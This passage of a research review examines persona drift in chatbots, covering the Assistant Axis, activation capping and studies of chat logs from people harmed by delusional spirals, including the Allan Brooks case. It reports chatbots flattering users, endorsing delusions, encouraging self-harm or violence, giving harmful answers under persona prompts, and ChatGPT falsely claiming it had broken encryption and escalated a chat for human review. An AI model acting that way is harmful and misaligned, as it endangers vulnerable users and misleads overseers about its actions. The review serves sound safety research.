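Here $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $p$, the projection of activations $h$ onto $v$, is the model's position on the axis. Suppose a model's activations were just two numbers, averaging (5, 1) for the default assistant and (1, 1) for the other roles. The difference is (4, 0), so $v$ is (1, 0). A reply with activations (2, 3) then has a projection of 2, which is closer to the other roles' average of 1 than to the assistant's average of 5.

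To check that the Assistant Axis meant something, the researchers calculated the direction along which the role averages alone varied most. In all three models, this second direction had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and characters such as ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The researchers had left the default assistant out of the calculation, but it still fell almost at the evaluators' extreme. At the middle layer, the two directions had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71, where 1 means identical directions and unrelated directions score close to 0.

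Pushing the activations along the axis also changed the models' behaviour. When Qwen had instructions to act as a debugger and a user asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering further often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role.

At least part of the axis seems to exist before chatbot training. The researchers took models trained only to predict text and steered them towards the assistant end of the axis. The models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose.

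The number is only a rough measure. The far end of the axis is the average of the roles on the list, so a different list would give a somewhat different axis. Together, all the directions that separate the roles account for only 19–34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chatbot replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the reply.

### Four kinds of conversation

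For the drift experiment, a second model played the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems (as in therapy) and the philosophy of AI. The researchers invented five users for each kind of conversation and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns in each. They ran these with every pairing of simulated user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) and chatbot (one of the three open models), for about 3,600 conversations in all. The chatbot had no system prompt, so fading attention to a system prompt can't explain the results.

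The models mostly stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but they moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user. Gemma also drifted in writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations.

Differences between kinds of conversation are weaker evidence of drift than movement within a conversation. A reply about grief differs from one about a software bug in vocabulary and tone, and some of that difference may show up on the Assistant Axis even if the model is playing the same character. When the researchers used the main direction among the roles instead of the Assistant Axis, scores fell over time in some therapy-like and philosophical conversations, while in others they just started lower.

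The simulated users were told to imitate a human seeking help, but also that the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the chatbot. One user complained that the chatbot was "still hedging" and performing a routine about the limits of its training. Anthropic presents the experiment as evidence that drift happens naturally, without a deliberate attack. That is fair in that nobody wrote a jailbreak, but in many of the philosophical conversations the user was pushing the model to stop talking like an assistant. The coding users had the same instructions and caused little drift, so the instructions alone weren't enough to cause substantial drift.

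### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moves a model along the axis, the researchers converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used the embeddings to predict the position of the model's next reply. With 15,000 messages for each model, the embeddings explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on its previous position.

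The model stayed near the assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. It moved away when they pressed it to reflect on itself, demanded that it describe its inner experience, asked it to write in a specific voice or disclosed emotional vulnerability.

This counts against the simplest kind of accumulation, in which each message pushes the model a certain distance from wherever it already is. In that case, the message should predict the change well. But the low figure for change is less informative than it looks, because even a model with no memory could produce it. Suppose that the position at turn $t$ is exactly $m_t$, a score for the latest message. The change is then $m_t - m_{t-1}$, which depends equally on a message that the regression leaves out. If the scores of consecutive messages have a correlation of $\rho$, the latest message explains this share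 of the variation in the change:

$$R^2 = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for two consecutive messages on one topic, the share is 0.10.

The high figure for position has problems too. Collecting 15,000 messages per model required pooling the four kinds of conversation, so the figure also reflects how well the embeddings distinguish between topics, such as a software bug and a bereavement. The regression also left out the model's previous position, so it can't compare that position's influence with the message's.

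More importantly, as the researchers note, the user's message depends on the conversation so far. If a chatbot encourages a strange idea at turn 5 and the user returns with a stranger one at turn 6, the regression attributes the model's next position entirely to the message at turn 6. A feedback loop between user and model could therefore produce the same $R^2$ as a model that ignores its history. The result makes it less likely that a model keeps drifting whatever the user writes, but it leaves open whether drift builds up through the exchange between them.

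### The same question after different histories

A better test of accumulation is to keep the last message fixed and change what comes before it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions in which people had worked with programming agents, sending between 28 and 2,484 messages each. At several points in a session, the researchers copied the context, told the model to set the task aside, and asked it a brief question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. One Claude model said it had no preferences after the filler, but chose Python after the real session.

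An LLM judge scored how closely each answer matched the manner of a typical assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. For Qwen 3 32B, one of the models in *The Assistant Axis*, the average score was lower after the real earlier conversation than after filler text in all 57 sessions, by an average of 0.47 points. The earlier conversation therefore affects the answers in a way that the latest message doesn't explain.

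However, the influence doesn't seem to grow as the session gets longer. In the main analysis of all 57 sessions, which used Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and declined slightly afterwards. Most of these tests gave the model a fixed-size window of text, which would hide a gradual build-up. A repeat with the full text found a change of only 0.01 from start to end, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18, wide enough to include a doubling of the average gap. The gap was about the same when the researchers shuffled the text or replaced it with text from an unrelated session. It seems to depend on the model having done real work, rather than on anything specific that happened.

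These results are consistent with the finding in *The Assistant Axis* that coding conversations stay stable. Ding and colleagues also asked 22 models plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, and 21 of them showed no gap. A drifted model may answer questions about code or geography as usual and show the drift only when a question allows a personal answer.

The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.17 according to the main judge, but the averages from five different judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and their combined estimate was 0.04. It is also debatable whether a chatbot's preference for Python is a problem.

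The main advantage of Ding and colleagues' study is that it covers models whose activations outsiders can't examine. The three models in *The Assistant Axis* weren't frontier models even when the paper appeared, and none of them reasoned in writing before replying (Qwen was tested with that mode switched off). In tests from September 2026, Ding and colleagues found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. These results show that not all newer models are immune to drift, and that you can't infer a model's stability from its general ability.

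### Position and harmful replies

Drift along the axis matters mainly if models behave worse at some points on it than at others. To test this, *The Assistant Axis* combined its 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges. It followed each exchange with 440 different harmful questions, one at a time, and measured how often the model gave a harmful answer.

The further a model was from the assistant end in the opening exchange, the more often its next reply was harmful. The correlation was moderate, from 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model, so position accounted for 15–27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies between openings. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. When models were far from that end, the character they were playing mattered a lot. An angel and a demon were about equally distant from the assistant, but the model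 gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

The instruction to play a demon could affect both the model's position and the harm, so the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other. Steering is better evidence because it changes the position without changing the instructions. The researchers tested this with prompts that told a model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. These prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a character. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful replies significantly. Steering away raised them only slightly, perhaps because the rates were already high.

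### Conversations that went wrong, and one that recovered

The researchers also followed individual conversations, in which a person or a model played the user. In one, a user tried to convince Qwen that it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but its position fell as the user kept rejecting its answers. By the time the user mentioned their family was worried, Qwen was telling them they weren't losing touch with reality and were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Qwen promised a traumatised and increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever. Llama claimed a special relationship with a user who had grown attached to it, then failed to recognise that the user was in a suicidal crisis and encouraged them.

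In these conversations, the user's distress or conviction rose as the model's position fell. The conversations illustrate what drift can look like, but they can't show whether the user or the model was responsible. The researchers designed them to bring out concerning replies, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

A model can also drift back towards the assistant end. In another conversation, the user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. Qwen immediately moved away from the assistant end and answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research. Qwen moved back towards the assistant end with each explanation it gave, and when the user next asked for something illegal, it refused in half of the repeated runs. The researchers call this tendency to return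 to the default persona an "Assistant attractor".

The return on the axis is expected if position depends mostly on the latest message. The refusals are more interesting because Qwen refused a harmful request while the role instruction was still in the context. But the request, for help with a fake passport, was new, and Qwen might have refused it at the start too. Asking for the passport immediately after the role instruction would test this.

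*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an unwanted return to the default persona. After a series of automated check-ins, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, started to treat Paul as somebody else. A software fault had removed the persona instructions from the system prompt on every turn after the first, although the conversation history was intact. In a reconstruction, 37 of 40 sessions with the fault failed in some way, such as treating Paul as a third party, while none of the 20 sessions with the instructions restored did.

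The agent failed in all 10 sessions that had only one automated check-in, and the failure rate was the same after 15. When the agent had instead talked with a person and behaved as Paul in that conversation, it continued as Paul in all 20 tests. The model's own recent replies could therefore substitute for the missing instructions for at least one more turn.

The agent could also seem to recover when it hadn't. Once ordinary conversation had resumed, Fraile Navarro asked the agent who the user was talking to, and it answered mainly as Paul in only one of 18 sessions. All 17 agents that had kept their instructions answered mainly as Paul. This is a good reason to measure activations as well as read replies, though the study measured none. It is weaker evidence for an attractor created by training, because the software's long system prompt was still in place and the model may have followed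 that.

### Activation capping

If leaving the assistant region causes harm, keeping the model inside it should help. *Activation capping* does this by setting a minimum for the projection and correcting the activations whenever they fall below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $\tau$ is the minimum projection, so despite the name it is a floor. The earlier reply has activations (2, 3) and $v$ is (1, 0), so the projection is 2. If the floor is 5, $\min(2-5,\,0)$ is −3, and subtracting −3 times $v$ adds 3 in the direction of the assistant, which changes the activations to (5, 3). The second number stays the same because the rule affects only the part that lies along the axis. If the projection had been 7, $\min(7-5,\,0)$ would be 0 and the activations would not change.

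The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama. It had useful effects only when they applied it to several neighbouring layers at once, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. These settings reduced harmful replies to the persona-based prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%.)

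After a 60% reduction, prompts that had drawn harmful replies 65–89% of the time would still draw them 26–35% of the time. The reduction may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and floors using the same tests they used to measure it.

The best floor was close to the default assistant's average position, so capping must also adjust a sizeable share of ordinary activations, although Anthropic describes it as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. The benchmark results suggest that this does little damage to the skills they test. A floor can't correct faults in the default persona, such as a tendency to flatter users from the first reply.

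The researchers also switched capping on and replayed the conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages. Qwen stopped endorsing the user's theory about its consciousness and suggested that the isolated user connect with other people. Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. These replies are much better, and because only the activations changed, the improvement is good evidence that the axis has a causal role. As in other replays, though, the user couldn't react to the new replies.

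Ding and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tried to reverse the drift that a long coding session had caused in Qwen 3 32B. They pushed the model's activations back along the same axis, which restored its position as intended, but the judge's scores didn't recover. If anything, the model's answers became slightly less like those of a typical assistant. This suggests that a model's position on the axis shouldn't be treated as the persona itself. However, the test was small, with three steering strengths and a baseline. It also changed only one layer, and the original researchers had found that capping needs several.

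### Whether the direction keeps its meaning

The axis comes from short exchanges in which a system prompt assigned the role, but the researchers used it to measure conversations of up to 15 turns. Those measurements are valid only if the axis represents the same thing at turn 15 as at turn 1. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does.

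They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to tell true answers to yes/no questions from false ones. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, the measure is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

The margin is positive when the classifier separates the answers correctly and negative when it gets them backwards. The researchers then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The margin stayed positive throughout for general science questions, but it became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. For those questions, the direction that had indicated a true answer now indicated a false one. The same happened when Gemma wrote its own replies. A story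 presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a single direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They didn't test the Assistant Axis, and capping still improved late replies, which suggests that its direction hadn't reversed in those conversations. But a projection of 2 may represent a different internal state at turn 15 than at turn 1.

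Their preferred explanation is that the model takes on a role the conversation suggests and answers in that role. This supports the idea behind the axis but undermines using a fixed direction to measure it.

A direction can also look convincing but fail validation. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a search for a direction that separates giving in to a user's pushback from standing firm. Like the Assistant Axis, the candidate directions were calculated as a difference between two averages. In both models, directions that appeared good failed a set of validation checks, although a control direction passed. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the Assistant Axis has support from steering experiments, which the failed directions lack. Still, the result is a good reason to check any new axis before using it to monitor conversations.

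Even a reliable Assistant Axis would measure only how far a model is from the assistant character, so it would not distinguish an angel from a demon, which are equally far away. Later work has started to look for more specific directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and examines which of a model's internal features push it towards the assistant or towards other personas. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) adapts the role-playing method to particular kinds of bad behaviour. For example, its deception axis contrasts eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, with seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. An equivalent axis for sycophancy might give a more useful warning in long conversations with vulnerable users, because a chatbot can flatter someone while still sounding like an assistant.

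## Chat logs from people who were harmed

Most reports of chatbots feeding delusions involve ChatGPT. Outsiders can't measure its activations, so the main evidence is the saved conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, supplied by 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many belonged to a support group run by the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people affected by delusional spirals, and some had appeared in widely shared news stories.

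Half of the conversations in the logs had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. One participant accounts for 31% of all the messages and three participants for 57%, while five people supplied only one conversation each. Figures that pool all the messages therefore mostly reflect a few very heavy users.

### How the spirals began

Nine of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether AI is sentient. Six included rituals, such as a special greeting one user adopted to confirm they were still talking to the same chatbot. One participant died by suicide.

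Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a usual pattern in which a person presents a strange or grandiose idea and the chatbot affirms it, sometimes helping to build on it. The researchers' summaries of individual cases are more varied. In one, the chatbot gave a mistaken explanation of some physics, and the user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. Another user asked for mind-blowing insights, and the chatbot produced a new theory of physics that the two then developed together. A third, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a character and fell in love with it after it produced love letters. At least some of the false ideas seem to have come from the chatbot, although a few lines of summary can't establish who contributed what to a log of several thousand messages.

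### Labelling the messages

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do. They based the codes on their reading of the logs and on psychiatric questionnaires and diagnostic manuals. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health and harm, and each applies either to the user's messages or to the chatbot's. The definitions are quite detailed. For example, the code for romantic interest from the chatbot includes flirting and roleplay with the user, but excludes a love poem the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else.

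An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every message from 0 to 10 for each code, using the three messages before it as context. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the researchers set the cutoff at 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

To check the judge, they took ten messages that it had flagged for each code and ten random ones, 560 in total. Three members of the team labelled each message without seeing the judge's labels. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

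$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels that match and $p_e$ is the share expected to match by chance. The judge matched the majority of the three people on 77.9% of messages, and about 48.9% would have matched by chance, so kappa was 0.566. Agreement among the people was 0.613. The judge's score is only slightly lower, but the comparison favours the judge because the majority of three raters is more consistent than any one of them.

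The judge's mistakes were mostly false positives. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages that people had marked, but it flagged 116 that they hadn't. Even among the 280 random messages, it flagged 49 and people marked 25. Many of the study's rates are therefore probably too high, by an amount that depends on the code. The table shows how often chatbots displayed some of the behaviours, averaged so that every participant counts equally, and how many of the judge's flags people confirmed.

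| Chatbot behaviour | Share of chatbot messages | Flags confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Uses metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claims abilities it doesn't have | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
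| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figures for sentience and romantic interest look reliable. Chatbots implied that they had feelings or were conscious in all but one of the 19 logs, and every participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. People rejected most of the judge's flags for it, but they also disagreed with each other so often (kappa was 0.167) that their majority view isn't a good standard either.

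Moore and colleagues report that chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. Most of that figure comes from the code in the table's first row, which covers any explicit praise or reassurance, whether or not the user deserved it. For example, replying "Great idea" to a sensible plan for dinner would match. Sycophancy in the stricter sense must therefore be less common than 70%. The study also doesn't report how often the same code matches in conversations that harmed nobody.

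### What followed within three messages

The researchers also examined which behaviours tend to follow each other. For every message with some code $X$, they checked whether code $Y$ appeared at least once in the next three messages. They compared the result with a baseline calculated from $p$, the overall share of messages with code $Y$:

$$P_{\text{baseline}} = 1 - (1-p)^3$$

The preprint reports that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. According to the chart caption, these numbers are odds ratios, so the change in probability is smaller than they suggest. Pooled across the logs, about 21.5% of chatbot messages expressed romantic interest, which gives a baseline of 52%. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that probability to about 89%. For sentience, the same calculation gives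 a rise from about 56% to 83%.

A comparison with all the logs can't separate the effect of a user's message on the chatbot's reply from the effect of being in a romantic conversation. If all of the chatbots' romantic messages came from a third of the material, about 65% of chatbot messages there would be romantic. The three messages after a user's normally include two replies, so the chance that at least one reply is romantic would be 87%, whatever the user had just written, which is nearly the observed figure. However, the baseline is too high because it allows three chances for a romantic reply instead of two, so the real contrast is larger than 7.4. Comparing romantic and ordinary messages from the same user within one conversation would be a fairer test.

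The judge's labelling may also have created some of the pattern. Its input included the three messages before the one it was labelling. Its instructions were to use them only to clarify meaning, but a romantic message from the user could still have led it to label an ambiguous reply as romantic.

Mehta and colleagues used the same 19 people's logs to test whether chatbots influenced users or only echoed them. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs, but these percentages don't show who influenced whom. The researchers therefore fitted their statistical model of the conversations twice, once in full and once without any influence from chatbot to user. The full version predicted users' messages better, by far more than chance would explain.

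With 180,921 user messages, however, even a slight improvement will pass a significance test. This one raised the probability that the model assigned to each correct label by a factor of about 1.008 on average. Mehta and colleagues are also cautious about claiming causation. If a chatbot's past messages help to predict a user's next message, beyond what the user's own past messages predict, the timing is consistent with the chatbot influencing the user, but a third factor could still produce the relationship. For example, a worsening mental state might show up first in how the chatbot elaborates on the user's hints and only later in the user's explicit claims. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that encourages delusions would settle the matter, but it would be unethical.

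### Messages that predict long conversations

In a second analysis, Moore and colleagues looked at how much of a conversation remained after each kind of message. They fitted the equation

$$\ln R = b_0 + b_1 c + b_2 f + \text{noise}$$

where $R$ is the number of messages still to come, $c$ is 1 if the current message has the code and 0 if it doesn't, and $f$ is the fraction of the conversation already completed. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after one that didn't. Chatbot messages that implied sentience predicted continuations more than 50% longer.

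This sounds like evidence that romance keeps people talking, but the equation can't show that. If a conversation has $N$ messages in total, then $R = N(1-f)$, and so

$$\ln R = \ln N + \ln(1-f)$$

With $f$ held constant, only the total length, $N$, can vary. Halfway through a 100-message conversation, 50 messages remain, and halfway through a 1,000-message conversation, 500 remain. The coefficient $b_1$ therefore reflects the total length of the conversations that contained romantic messages. It would be much the same if the length of very long conversations led to romance, and only near the end.

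The researchers suggest in their abstract that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations. A better analysis would take conversations that reached, say, a 50th message and compare how much longer they lasted depending on whether that message was romantic. Even then, people already attached to the chatbot might be more likely both to receive romantic messages and to stay.

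The evidence on drift is ambiguous in the same way. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers suggest that safeguards may weaken as a chat goes on, which would fit OpenAI's own statement about long chats. But users who want a romantic partner may also talk for longer.

### Replies to people in crisis

Two of the researchers read every message that the judge had flagged, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. In the three messages after a user expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases. It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

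When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. The study's preprint gives the encouragement figure as 17% in the main text but 33.3% in a chart. The researchers' summary of the published version uses 33.3%, so that is the better figure to use. They smoothed the percentages slightly by adding the equivalent of two typical cases. Without smoothing, the counts are 28 of 82 messages for encouragement and 14 of 82 for discouragement. Since 14 of 82 is 17%, the preprint's main text probably gives the discouragement figure by mistake.

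A bigger problem is that the researchers reviewed the users' messages by hand but relied on the judge for the chatbots' replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only three of the ten replies that the judge had flagged for facilitating violence. The same was true for discouraging violence and for facilitating self-harm. The true figure could therefore be considerably lower than 33.3%. Cutting it by two thirds would be a mistake, though, because some of the wrong flags were on messages about imaginary weapons or resurrection, and a flag that follows a real threat is more likely to be right. The 33.3% also comes from very few people. Only two participants sent five or more messages with violent thoughts, and only three sent five or more about suicide or self-harm. Futurism quotes Moore calling these conversations "edge cases" among the participants, though Moore also describes the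 failures as obviously concerning.

Some of the failures were clearly real. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and endorsed revenge if he still wanted it after that.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

An individual's chat logs show how a belief grows over weeks better than totals and averages do. The best public evidence comes from the logs of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, who later helped Moore and colleagues find participants. Over three weeks in May 2025, Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics on which the world's safety depended.

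Two detailed accounts draw on the transcript. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed it for the New York Times, in an article that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, then went through more than a million words of it with Brooks's permission for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

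The conversation began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi, after his son had shown him a video about it. They moved on to number theory and physics, and Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, saw this as the point where the chatbot's tone changed from straightforward to flattering. ChatGPT then described Brooks's vague idea about mathematics and time as revolutionary. Around midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

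On the fifth day Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. It told him that the new mathematics could be valuable in cryptography and other fields, and he asked for proof. At first it wrote real programs to break codes. When these made little progress, it falsely reported that it had cracked the encryption that protects global payments. If that were true, the world's computer systems were in danger, so the chatbot told Brooks to warn people. He sent security experts and government agencies messages that it had drafted, but almost nobody answered. The chatbot told him that his findings were too serious for a reply, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him. By then it was also proposing inventions such as a levitation machine. According to Adler, it presented supposed signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

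No single step was as strange as the belief Brooks ended up with. He speculated early on and asked for proof, but the chatbot did most of the escalating, including reporting a false success that turned a hobby into an emergency. The lack of replies might have ended the story, but it was taken as evidence for it.

Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. It reassured him every time. These checks were much less useful than they must have seemed, because the model answered each one with its earlier reassurances in its context. Its own replies also made up over 90% of the record, since it wrote more than a million words and Brooks wrote about 90,000.

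### A second opinion from Gemini

The delusion ended when Brooks described the discoveries to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini's reply put the chance that they were real at close to 0%. The Times journalists attribute this to Gemini starting fresh, with the whole scenario in one message instead of piece by piece.

They also ran a small replay test, which supports this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 continued excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, and both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever the excerpt began. For example, when Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, both models confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

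Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages. A model could therefore go along with the story after a short stretch in which another chatbot was already doing so, without three weeks of context. This counts against the idea that the conversation's length was to blame, although length may have been necessary to get Brooks himself to that point. The comparison with Gemini's sceptical answer isn't quite fair, however, because Brooks had asked Gemini to assess a set of claims, whereas not all the messages in the replays were requests for an assessment. The version of Gemini may also have differed. A cleaner test would put the same question at the end of both contexts.

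### What ChatGPT claimed about itself

ChatGPT misrepresented its abilities throughout the conversation. It told Brooks that it could work on its own while he slept, which it couldn't. After the delusion ended, Brooks wanted to report what had happened, and ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked whether this was true, it repeated the claim. Hours later, it wrote that the conversation had several critical flags and was awaiting human review.

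OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to start a human review and couldn't see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat. ChatGPT had insisted so strongly that it could start a review that Adler, who knew how the systems worked, had begun to wonder whether OpenAI had added the feature, as Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

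The chatbot made these false promises after it had admitted that the mathematics was worthless. The story had changed from a great discovery to a scandal, and the model adapted by claiming whatever powers the new story required. A chatbot that has given up a delusion has therefore not necessarily returned to its normal behaviour. Brooks also wrote directly to OpenAI's support staff, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him.

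### What OpenAI's classifiers flagged

In early 2025, OpenAI and MIT released classifiers, automated tests that detect patterns in a chatbot's messages, as part of their research on users' emotional wellbeing. Adler ran them on Brooks's transcript. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with the user and more than 90% for affirming the user's uniqueness. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had the means to detect the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

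The flags are good evidence that the chatbot's flattery was easy to detect, but it is less clear that they would have made a good alarm. That depends on how often the same classifiers flag harmless conversations, and a chatbot that agrees with nearly everyone would trigger them constantly. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so an alarm that wrongly flagged 1% of them in a week would give staff seven million cases to review. Percentages for a whole transcript also don't show change over time. Measuring drift would require knowing whether agreement was already at 85% on the first afternoon or rose to that level later.

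Under OpenAI's crisis safeguards, ChatGPT suggested professional help and gave Brooks the number of a suicide hotline only after his delusion was over, when he wrote that the experience had made his mental health far worse. He had been skipping meals and sleeping little for three weeks, and had told the chatbot so. But he seemed excited rather than distressed, and a safeguard triggered by explicit distress will miss someone who believes they are about to save the world.

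### Who and what the logs leave out

Everyone in the study by Moore and colleagues had already reported harm, so the logs can show what harmful conversations contain, but not how often chatbots cause harm or which of their behaviours are dangerous. For example, the chatbots implied sentience in 21% of their messages, but without a comparison group, we don't know whether they do so just as often with heavy users who come to no harm. If they do, that behaviour can't distinguish the two groups.

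The participants are also unlikely to be typical of people who were harmed. They recognised what had happened to them (or someone else presumably did, for the participant who died), kept the records and agreed to share them. People who still hold their delusions wouldn't volunteer. The Human Line Project told Futurism that the findings match the 350 cases it has received, but those people selected themselves in much the same way, as did the nine people whom Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. Serious cases appear to be rare in general use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found severe potential for undermining a user's own judgement in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

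Most of the evidence concerns GPT-4o, which accounted for 81% of the chats where the researchers could identify the chatbot. GPT-5 accounted for 12%. For eight participants, the researchers couldn't identify the chatbot at all. They also found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats, but had too little data to compare the two models. The *DelusionEval* replays by Moore and colleagues cover newer models, which differ widely.

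The logs aren't a complete record of what the models received, either. ChatGPT's export files contain hidden messages, such as system instructions, that can affect a reply, but the researchers left them out of their analysis. When a user edited a message or asked for a new answer, the conversation split into branches, and the analysis followed only one. Toner suspects that ChatGPT's memory feature made delusional chats worse by carrying material from old conversations into new ones. A reply that seems unrelated to the rest of the transcript could therefore be a response to something the user wrote weeks before.

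A transcript also leaves out most of the user's life. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use at the time was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and the therapist he saw afterwards didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. All three could read the same messages and still disagree about whether the chatbot had caused an illness, worsened one, or persuaded a healthy person of something false.

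Collecting more volunteers' logs would reduce the random error in these studies but would not fix the selection problem. A proper comparison would match people who were harmed with others who talked to the same model for as long and about similar things. AI companies have the conversations needed for this. Moore and colleagues recommend that the companies share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm.

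## Large samples of ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues released in January 2026, examined a random sample of 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Unlike the logs from people who were harmed, this sample is mostly ordinary use, so it gives some idea of how common worrying conversations are. However, the researchers couldn't read the conversations or link those from the same person.

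### Analysing conversations without reading them

The researchers used Clio, a tool that lets Anthropic's staff study conversations without seeing the text. The analysis had four steps:

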